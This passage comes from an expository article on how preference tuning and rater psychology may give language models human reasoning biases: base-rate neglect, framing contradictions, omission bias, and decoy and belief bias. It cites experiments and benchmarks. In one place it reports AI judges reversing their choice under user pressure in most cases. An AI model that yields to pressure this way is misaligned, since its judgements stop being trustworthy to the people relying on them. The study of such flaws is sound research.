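Slovic and Tversky's second experiment is more directly relevant to preference labels. Another 39 people read and scored the arguments before making any choice. Their scores leaned towards Allais, but their later choices agreed with Savage. People can evidently rate one argument higher and then act on the other. Raters score answers without having to act on them, so labels might favour answer B even among people who would rely on something nearer 9% in their own decisions.

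Stanovich and West tested base rates themselves, in an experiment of 1999 that they summarise in the later article. One of their problems is a version of the Harvard disease problem, reworded to state that the test catches every case and that the person was chosen at random, so the right answer is just under 2%. In the other, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue, in a city where 15% of cabs are blue and the rest are green. Bayes' rule gives:

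(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41

Participants answered, then read an explanation of the Bayesian solution. On neither problem did their answers show a strong tendency to move towards it.

This psychological result should worry developers most, because the question is nearly the same as the patient's and the argument is the one answer A relies on. But it doesn't show which of two answers people would prefer. People who have committed to a number may defend it out of stubbornness, and might judge more openly if both numbers came from a stranger. The explanation may also have been hard to follow. If so, an answer that explained the problem by counting people could have done better.

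Stanovich and West considered whether Bayes' rule was the wrong standard for these problems. They borrowed Slovic and Tversky's principle that the better people understand a sound rule, the more readily they accept it. By that principle, an explanation that persuades nobody casts some doubt on applying Bayes' rule here. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, replied that there is little evidence that anyone can successfully use the principle to choose between rival standards.

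The doubt seems misplaced for the disease problem when it is reworded in this way. An answer of 95% is wrong no matter how many people still give it after the explanation. The cab problem is more open to dispute, because the share of blue cabs in the city may differ from their share in accidents. Unless the question rules out such a difference, it is contested whether preferring 80% to 41% is an error.

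### Predictions for answers A and B

Each row below uses the formula to make a prediction from one of these experiments. It assumes the gynaecologists' error rate of 60%, and that people respond to answer A as they responded to the sound argument in that experiment. The last column gives the tuned model's predicted behaviour under the ideal formula, with β = 1, λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds.

| Response to the sound argument | Unmoved (u) | Raters who prefer B | Tuned model gives B |
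|---|---|---|---|
| As in the die game | at most 0.39 | at most 23% | almost never |
| As with Linda | 0.76 | 46% | 17% |
| Nobody changes their mind | 1 | 60% | 98% |

The experiments therefore don't show whether preference labels would make a model more or less prone to the error. If raters behaved as people did on the Linda problem, a small majority would choose the right answer, and strong tuning would reduce the error. If they stuck to their first answers as firmly as Stanovich and West's participants seem to have, tuning would make the error almost universal. The gap between 46% and 60% is small enough that the wording of answer A, or the instructions to raters, could determine whether the error increases or decreases.

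### Which raters would choose the 90% answer

Choosing better-educated or more capable raters would probably help with some errors. Stanovich and West compared students' reasoning with their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, in samples of roughly 180 and 530. Scores on syllogisms correlated with SAT scores at 0.47 and 0.41. Students with higher SAT scores were also more likely to use base rates that had a causal connection to the outcome.

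On the disease and cab problems, by contrast, people who neglected the base rate had higher cognitive ability. Those who answered over 90% on the disease problem had higher ability than those who answered under 10%, and those who relied heavily on the witness had higher ability than those who gave the Bayesian answer. Stanovich and West suspect that many people who gave a low figure for the disease had not used Bayes' rule, because the same people paid less attention to statistics in other problems. Some may have repeated a small number from the question. Selecting raters by general ability could therefore help with invalid syllogisms but not with base-rate neglect, which it might even make worse.

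Training in statistics looks more promising. Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses to rate the probability of the two statements about Linda, and 36% rated the feminist bank teller higher, compared with 82% of 119 undergraduates. But when 32 doctoral students in decision science ranked eight statements with these two scattered among them, 85% made the error. Trained people seem to catch the mistake only when the comparison is plain. When they rate a pair of answers, the comparison is plain if one answer states the decisive step, but much less obvious if that step is buried in a long reply.

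Another of Stanovich and West's tasks suggests how answer A might look to a rater who misses its point. They asked students to imagine being a doctor whose patient has a red rash, and to choose which facts they would need in order to diagnose an invented disease called Digirosa. These are the shares who thought each fact necessary:

| Fact | Thought it necessary |
|---|---|
| How many people with the disease have the rash | 96.0% |
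| How many people without the disease have the rash | 54.3% |
| How many people have the disease | 41.5% |
| How many people do not have the disease | 2.8% |

Bayes' rule requires the first three facts, and only 13.4% of students chose exactly those. Answer B relies on the one fact almost everybody considers relevant. Answer A adds the false alarms and the base rate, which about half of raters like these students would consider irrelevant before reading an explanation. Students who chose the base rate had no higher SAT scores than those who left it out, but students who asked about people without the disease did score higher. Raters with higher SAT scores might therefore respond more to the 89 false alarms in answer A than to the statement that the disease is rare.

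### Persuasive detail in everyday answers

Textbook probability problems are rare in ordinary requests, but conjunction errors can occur in any forecast or explanation. Each added detail makes it less probable, though it often sounds more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman found that professionals can give a specific scenario a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. In July 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them working analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave a typical estimate of 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group gave 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second scenario is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

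Doctors made the same mistake about symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank the likely symptoms of patients such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. When a list included an unlikely symptom, such as partial paralysis, both alone and combined with a typical one, such as shortness of breath, the doctors ranked the combination as more likely in 91% of cases on average. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several, so they had not misread the question.

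The conjunction fallacy is much more common when the details seem causally linked. Asked to choose which was more probable for a man drawn from a health survey, 58% of 115 students chose that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 over that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the error rate fell to 29% of 90.

Raters often have to choose between a simple prediction and a more detailed one. Suppose someone asks what will happen to their employer next year. One reply predicts job cuts, and another predicts that the company will lose its largest customer and cut jobs as a result. The second reply tells a better story, and a rater who picks it because it seems more likely has committed the conjunction fallacy. But the rater may also prefer it because it gives a reason and something to watch for, which is not a mistake. The label is the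 same in both cases, so unless the replies include probabilities, it would be hard to show that the preference was an error, even if thousands of such labels did teach a model to favour elaborate forecasts over simple ones.

### How tuning changes the use of a stated base rate

If tuning taught models to neglect base rates, a tuned model should respond less to a stated base rate than its base model does. Laubrock (2026) made this comparison in *Represented but misread*, using six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions.

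The models classified German texts, such as chat messages and newspaper articles, as written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Laubrock compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "AI" and "human" as its next word, rather than using a written reply.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a text came from an AI equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. Changing the share from 20% to 80% moves the odds before reading from 1:4 to 4:1. The text stays the same, so the final odds should be 16 times higher, whatever the text contains and however well the model can read it. Laubrock works with the natural logarithm of the odds, which should rise by ln 16, or 2.77.

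The base models shifted by between 0.18 and 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the required amount. After tuning, five of the six shifted too far, by between 3.67 and 10.93. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, hardly changed.

Laubrock repeated the test on three of the model families, using a sentence that gave the human share first. The table shows those results converted back into odds.

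| Model | Base model multiplies the odds by | Tuned model multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 273 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 | 79 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Bayes' rule | 16 | 16 |

All three base models gave the base rate too little weight, as people usually do. After tuning, two gave it too much weight and the third still gave it too little. Wording also had a large effect. When the AI share was named first, the tuned Gemma model multiplied the odds by about 42,000 instead of 273.

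The medical question shows roughly how large these errors are. A reasoner who gave the base rate 6% of its proper weight would put the chance of disease at about 88%, close to answer B. Half the proper weight would give about 50%, and 1.3 times the proper weight about 2%. Most of the tuned models gave the base rate too much weight, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect and errs in the same direction as the gynaecologists who said 1%. These figures are only an illustration, because a model that answers the medical question in words can work through the arithmetic.

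Some of the overshoot occurred because tuned models gave more extreme odds in general, which also widened the differences between texts from the same kind of author. Laubrock therefore also measured the shift relative to those differences. With the original wording, five model families gave the base rate more weight relative to the texts, and OLMo 3 Think gave it less. With the human share named first, the base rate gained weight in Gemma and stayed about level in OLMo 2. The tuned models' shifts were also less consistent, varying considerably from text to text, whereas Bayes' rule requires the same shift for every text.

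A tuned model may also treat the stated share as a hint about which answer the user expects, rather than as evidence to combine with the text. That would also be a failure to apply Bayes' rule, but a different one from the failure in answer B. Laubrock presents 2.77 as a reference point, not as a value every sensible judge must match. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that tuning makes models ignore base rates.

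### Which stage of training could be responsible

The difference between a base model and its finished version reflects all the training in between. For these models, that included instruction tuning and, depending on the model, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base models' underweighting must come from pretraining or from how the prompt works on an untuned model, because raters had not yet influenced them. The overshoot arose somewhere in the later training, but the comparison can't show whether preference labels caused it. Even if it arose during preference tuning, human raters might not be responsible, because AI judges may have supplied the labels.

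For three of the base models, the developers also released versions saved after each stage. Laubrock used them to trace a different measure, d′, which is zero when a model cannot tell the two kinds of text apart and negative when it tends to get them the wrong way round. These are the results for summaries of textbook chapters:

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
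| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

In both models, d′ fell during instruction tuning, before preference training, and changed little in later stages. Apertus lost a modest ability to tell the texts apart, while OLMo 2, which had none to begin with, fell further below zero. Most of the other comparisons showed the same timing. In one exception, the conversational version of OLMo 3 got worse at judging chat messages only at the preference stage, where d′ fell from −0.09 to −0.30. Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of the overshoot, but these results don't establish it, because the response to a stated base rate may have changed at a different stage from the ability to read the texts.

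Laubrock also ran a training experiment relevant to how much data it takes to change a model's judgements. Several copies of the OLMo 2 base model were trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and some were also trained on 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The extra examples made the model better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but they made it favour the wrong answer on chat messages, apparently because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat.

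The model in this experiment was trained to imitate correct answers, without preference labels. The added examples made up 9% of its training data, probably a far larger share than probability problems have in ordinary preference data. But the outcome suggests that adding a batch of correctly labelled medical questions may not fix base-rate neglect. A model could learn from them that the right answer is usually a low number, and then give a low number even when the disease is common.

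## Framing effects in answers and in labels

Even an expert rater can't find a framing effect by reading one answer, because the effect shows only when someone compares the answers to two wordings, and the rater sees just one. The mistake in the 90% answer is easier to catch, since a rater who knows Bayes' rule can find it by reading that answer alone. Later events can't reveal a framing effect either, although they can show that an overconfident answer was wrong.

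### Two winning answers that contradict each other

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that 90% of people survive a certain operation and asks whether to have it. Another patient with the same illness asks the same question but writes that 10% of people die. The model drafts two replies to each patient, one recommending the operation and one advising against it. The recommendation reads well after the first question because nine in ten patients survive, while the warning reads well after the second because a one-in-ten chance of dying is a serious risk.

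Suppose 70% of raters choose the recommendation after the first question and 70% choose the warning after the second. With β = 1, λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal formulas for reward fitting and preference tuning give these results:

| What the patient wrote | Raters who choose the recommendation | Its reward advantage | Tuned model recommends the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% survive" | 70% | +0.85 | over 99.9% |
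| "10% die" | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.1% |

Both replies won their comparisons, but they give opposite advice to two identical patients. The raters' choices differ by 40 percentage points between the wordings, which would be a bias score of 0.40. The tuned model's score is almost 1, the highest possible.

The raters may not have been swayed by the framing themselves. Some may have preferred the reply that used the patient's own framing because that is often a good quality. The 70% figure is invented, and none of the studies discussed here measured such a rate with real raters and chatbot replies.

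### Why fitting a reward model does not remove the contradiction

Developers fit a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions of the labels get worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, write out the usual version. When every label names a winner, it reduces to:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

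The loss is a sum over the comparisons in the dataset, and each term depends only on the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. No term links the answer about surviving to the answer about dying, so a contradiction between them adds nothing to the loss.

In this example, the contradictory rewards in the table have a lower loss than any rewards that give the recommendation the same advantage under both wordings. The contradictory rewards have an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.611, per label. If the advantage had to be the same under both wordings, the loss would be lowest at an advantage of zero, because the labels split evenly overall. The average loss would then be ln 2, or 0.693, per label.

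Preference tuning doesn't correct framing effects, because the reward model scores each reply on its own and the KL penalty is computed one prompt at a time. DPO trains on the same preference pairs and also treats each one separately.

A tuned model could still be consistent by luck. A reward model is a single network, so training it on one prompt affects its scores on similar prompts. If the data contained only the survival wording, the reward model might carry the preference for surgery over to the mortality wording. Raters might also prefer replies that give both figures, whichever one the patient mentioned. Tuning would then teach the model to give both, which might make its advice depend less on the wording. But to penalise the contradiction itself, a developer has to compare answers to both prompts, for example by rewarding consistency across wordings.

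### When wording changes the label

Wording can also affect the label directly. The same rater may judge the same content differently when the prompt is rephrased or the instructions contain a different question about the content.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the first of these in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 281 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

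| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages matter more for training than the individual swings. Many people gave the two app prompts very different ratings, but the differences went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so they would act as noise in a large dataset. The reactor ratings mostly moved in one direction, and collecting more ratings would not remove that shift. People thought it more harmful to ask how to "override" the controls while "ignoring alarms" than to ask how to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

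The study cannot show how much of the individual variation comes from wording, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. People's ratings can vary even when the wording stays the same. In PRISM, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paired prompts are also not perfectly equivalent. For example, one of the Goldman Sachs prompts is about senior executives' degrees in general, and the other is about the chief executive's. A single researcher decided which prompts matched.

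Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two pairs showed a statistically significant shift. The researchers add that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are somewhat hard to reconcile, because even if two people had moved across the whole scale on both pairs, the averages would have changed by only about 13 points. The other participants' ratings must therefore have shifted in the same direction. With so few people and prompts, the survey does little more than justify running a larger one.

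The same paper's headline finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure doesn't measure wording effects. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. They then simulated panels of five raters drawn from the half who varied least. On 17 prompts, the verdict differed from that of panels drawn from all raters. But a theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully tells them apart can look inconsistent by this measure. Panels drawn from the half who varied most also changed the verdict on 11 prompts, so some of the reversals would probably occur with any smaller pool of raters.

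### Changing the question put to raters

These ratings concern single prompts, whereas a preference label compares two answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested comparisons, though their raters judged how a vehicle moved in a simple game, not a chatbot's replies. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. In some pairs, one path had earned more points so far but the other reflected better decisions, so "which is better?" had two defensible answers.

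In one experiment, the researchers changed only the question that raters answered about each pair. The raters' choices moved towards the criterion the new question was meant to bring out, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria and settings. Training people to apply a criterion and showing them the relevant numbers both worked better. The raters' goals stayed the same throughout, so the labels changed because of how the researchers asked for them.

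Something similar could happen with the two replies to the medical question. Raters asked which reply is more accurate might check the arithmetic and choose the 9% reply, while raters asked which reply they would rather receive might choose the kinder 90% reply. Nobody has tested this, and Lambert notes more generally that the effect of subtle changes to a labelling interface is not well studied.

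Wu argues that RLHF depends on preferences being independent of how people are asked, so that labels collected from different people, in different contexts and with different framings are interchangeable. The choice-swapping experiment, in which people missed 91% of the swaps, is weaker evidence against this than it first appears, because each swap came after the person had chosen and could not alter the label. The experiment does show that people often don't hold these preferences firmly enough to notice a reversal, so a change of wording could plausibly change them. The same 50 people agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

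Wu's results for AI judges bear more directly on wording. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and then received a follow-up message. When the message calmly misstated the model's choice, nine of the 15 accepted the misstatement in no more than 1.5% of cases. When it stated the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median model among the 13 with clean data did so 91.4% of the time. A label from such a judge depends heavily on the rest of the conversation. However, most labelling pipelines ask a judge only once, without such pressure, so the figure is of little use for assessing ordinary AI labels.

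### Moral advice that flips with the question

Finished chatbots contradict themselves in the way the surgery example suggests. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies.

| Study | Participants | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the US | 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good | Models favoured inaction more than people did in the dilemmas, and were more altruistic in the conflicts |
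| 2 | 474 | Reworded dilemmas | Models again favoured inaction, and most also leaned towards answering "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both tendencies appeared again |
| 4 | Models only | Three versions of Llama 3.1 | Both tendencies appeared only in the chatbot version |

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the first study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work.

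Omission bias, the preference for inaction, could override the models' altruism. When helping others meant taking action, both models and people chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it in 99.25% of cases on average. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports these figures and illustrates the tendency to answer "no" with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Asked whether the person should leave the call and help, a model answers "no". Asked whether the person should stay on the call rather than help, it also answers "no", so its advice changes from staying to leaving when the question is reworded.

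In the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite phrasings of the same question, while the four models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. It is hard to defend advice that depends on which phrasing the user chose, even though philosophers can defend a preference for inaction.

Raters would have had little chance of catching this, because the person who asks whether to leave the call and the person who asks whether to stay each see only a single cautious, well-argued "no". Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people can't detect such biases by evaluating individual answers alone, and that developers need consistency tests like those in cognitive psychology. The form of the reward model's loss supports his point.

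### Whether Study 4 isolates preference labels

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues investigated where the two tendencies come from. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with its chatbot version and with Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission bias and a strong lean towards "no", while the base model and Centaur did not.

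This is good evidence that the tendencies did not come straight from pretraining. The Centaur comparison also shows that further training does not automatically produce them, so something specific to the chatbot training must matter.

The comparison with the base Llama doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels, because it covers both instruction tuning and preference tuning. The example answers used in instruction tuning could teach a model to be cautious before any rater compares two replies, especially if they include many polite refusals. Developers also write safety rules, which shape both the examples and the labels. And base models don't reliably answer questions, so if the base Llama's choices were partly haphazard, they could have hidden a bias that was already there before chatbot training made it visible.

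Cheung and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications", which fits the evidence. Maier went further in the interview and said that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had caused the biases. That may be true, but testing it would require a version of Llama saved after instruction tuning and before preference tuning.

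### Omission bias or a preference for "no"

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes OMIT, a benchmark that extends Cheung and colleagues' approach from 13 moral dilemmas to 218 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions with the same possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to a different outcome in each.

In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Consistently choosing the deer's death means answering "yes" and then "no", and consistently choosing its survival means the reverse. Answering "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. OMIT counts only this pattern as omission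 bias, so a consistent preference for either outcome doesn't count.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

The first two columns need to be read together because a model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both just as often, without favouring inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicts itself less often than Grok 4.3, but its contradictions almost always favour inaction. Grok's are split fairly evenly, and Gemini's mostly favour intervention.

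These rates are higher than ordinary moral questions would produce, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which AI personas following different moral theories disagreed. On average, the eight models in their main test answered "no" to both about 30% of the time on the chosen scenarios and 17% of the time on a random sample of all the valid ones.

If Meta tuned the two Llama models on similar data, the labels alone can't explain why the smaller one answered "no" to both questions more than four times as often as the larger one. Lee and colleagues found that the smaller model did this more often in all three families where they compared a smaller model with a larger one. They did not test models at different stages of training.

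When the eight models reasoned step by step before answering, the share of "no" to both fell from 30% to 14%, but "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. Telling the models to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised "no" to both to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that, because this prompt first asked for a tentative answer, the models committed to inaction early and then rationalised it.

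In both versions of every OMIT scenario, doing nothing means answering "no". A model that leans towards the word "no" would therefore score as biased towards inaction, even if it did not otherwise favour inaction. This weakness matters for interpreting Cheung and colleagues' results.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of an answer's wording, position and meaning in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. The questions asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action. Some trials listed "yes" first, some listed "no" first, and others replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent yes-no bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for the other −0.21. With neutral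 labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

Other models show the opposite tendency. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-no questions (−0.08), but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). A preference among raters for cautious advice would not easily explain either pattern, since one is mostly a bias towards a particular word and position on the page, and the other is a bias towards agreement.

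Raters also seldom compare one-word answers. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, a second model could classify those decisions reliably. The decisions also agreed fairly closely with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation 0.87). Some of the contradictions in yes-no tests may therefore come from the answer format and be rarer in the longer replies that users read and raters judge.

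## Bias tests before and after tuning

If training on preference labels gives a model a bias, the model should show more of that bias after preference tuning than just before. Testing this requires both versions of the model, and companies rarely release the earlier one. Researchers have often compared base models with finished ones instead, or tested finished models alone, and then inferred which stage of training was responsible.

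### What a bias score records

Itzhak and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using matched prompts, with 504 bias-inducing and 336 neutral prompts for the certainty effect. If the prompts were independent, target choices of 90% and 70% would give a bias score of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.26. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers made the prompts by filling different sums and probabilities into three main templates.

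They also tested decoys and belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In the decoy tests, the neutral prompt offers two products and the bias-inducing prompt adds a third that is worse than the target. The target can be the more expensive or the cheaper of the original two, so there are two decoy scores. In the belief tests, the neutral prompts contain made-up words. For example, if all zint are thade and some thade are snaff, it does not follow that some zint are snaff. The same argument about diamonds, gems and transparent things is equally invalid but more tempting, because some diamonds really are transparent.

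The two belief scores come from arguments where belief and logic agree, namely valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. A positive score means knowledge of the world helped the model reach the right answer. A model that relies on such knowledge will probably make mistakes when belief and logic conflict, but the scores don't measure how often.

A model can score near or below zero without reasoning well. In the decoy tests, the base model DaVinci almost always chose the last option listed, whatever the options were. Flan-T5, a tuned model from Google, chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time even without a decoy. Adding a decoy could hardly raise that share, and the model's score was −0.18.

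### From DaVinci to DaVinci-003

DaVinci is OpenAI's original GPT-3. Itzhak and colleagues treat DaVinci-002 as its instruction-tuned successor and DaVinci-003 as a version that also went through RLHF. T5 and Mistral are base models, and Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct are their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty effect | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
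|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The base models mostly scored near or below zero, while most of the tuned models' scores were clearly positive. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had no preference tuning, so these biases can appear without any preference labels.

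On this account of the models, only the step from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 added RLHF. The certainty score rose by 0.43 in that step, nearly two-thirds of its total increase. The belief score for invalid arguments was already 0.55 in DaVinci-002 and rose by only 0.10 in the same step. If RLHF caused these increases, it strengthened the certainty effect far more than belief bias. That would be the less worrying outcome, because people disagree about whether preferring a sure $3,000 is a mistake, whereas accepting an invalid argument is one.

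Itzhak and colleagues conclude that RLHF amplifies biases, but acknowledge that OpenAI has not published enough about these models to show whether RLHF alone caused the change. The new version may also have had different example answers or other changes. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it cannot show how much the scores would vary if OpenAI repeated the same training.

### More accurate and more biased

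The belief tests have right answers, so they measure accuracy as well as bias. Both rose from DaVinci to DaVinci-003. They can rise together because the bias score is the difference in accuracy between familiar and made-up subjects. Suppose a model guesses on every argument and gets half right on each kind of subject, so its bias score is zero. If it then learns to get 60% right on made-up subjects and 90% on familiar ones, it has become more accurate on both, but its bias score is now 0.30.

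GPT-4 was an exception to the pattern, answering correctly 84% of the time, more than any of the earlier GPT models, and its belief scores were lower than those of DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. Because GPT-4 sometimes refused to choose, Itzhak and colleagues compared it with DaVinci-003 using prompts that began with one unrelated worked example, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one.

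| Bias score, with one example | DaVinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy, dearer target | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Certainty effect | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.47 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 was less prone to the certainty effect and slightly less prone to belief bias, but a decoy swayed it strongly towards the more expensive product. Its training included mathematics problems meant to improve its reasoning, which may have helped with the belief-bias tests. A decoy problem has no correct answer, so the training would have been less useful there.

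These scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Adding one unrelated example cut DaVinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43. Base Mistral's score rose from 0.03 with no examples to 0.31 with several, which is about what Mistral-Instruct scored with none. Base Mistral therefore already had the tendency, and a few examples of the format brought it out. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain every increase after tuning.

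### Intuitive errors that disappeared in ChatGPT

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They gave OpenAI's models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is $0.40, but the right one is $0.20. The preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gives these results for 150 such puzzles:

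| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| DaVinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The oldest and smallest models rarely gave the tempting but wrong answer, because most of their replies were evasive or nonsensical. Larger models understood the puzzles well enough to give it, and the ChatGPT models then mostly avoided it. The same thing happened with 50 trick questions, such as where whales have their gills. DaVinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18% of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and ChatGPT-4 88%.

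These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. The rise that Itzhak and colleagues measured ends at DaVinci-003, where the fall that Hagendorff and colleagues measured begins. The tasks also differ, because careful work is enough to find the price of the camera but not to decide whether a shopper should buy the more expensive phone. GPT-4 could therefore solve nearly all the puzzles and still show the strongest decoy effect of the GPT models.

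The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, and DaVinci-003 did not. When Hagendorff and colleagues told DaVinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%, although many of its new answers were wrong in other ways. When they forbade ChatGPT-4 to explain its answers, its share rose only from 0% to 10%. Writing out the steps helped, but the newer models had also become better at answering immediately.

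Hagendorff and colleagues speculated that the cause might be a more elaborate form of RLHF, or that OpenAI might have trained the newer models on similar puzzles. They thought model size was an unlikely cause because OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning DaVinci-003 for chat. If RLHF did contribute, raters may have helped reduce reasoning errors by preferring answers that showed their working, even if they did not check it.

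Hagendorff and colleagues also write that OpenAI had used RLHF since DaVinci-002, which Itzhak and colleagues treat as a model without it. If they are right, the rise in the certainty score from 0.24 to 0.67 is not a change from a model without RLHF to one with it.

An error also counts as a human bias only if it resembles the mistake people make. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, GPT-3.5 gave the human-like wrong answer more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7% of cases. Most of the models' mistakes were unlike human ones. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that a bias has weakened, unless researchers count biased answers separately, as Hagendorff and colleagues did.

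### Thirty biases in finished models

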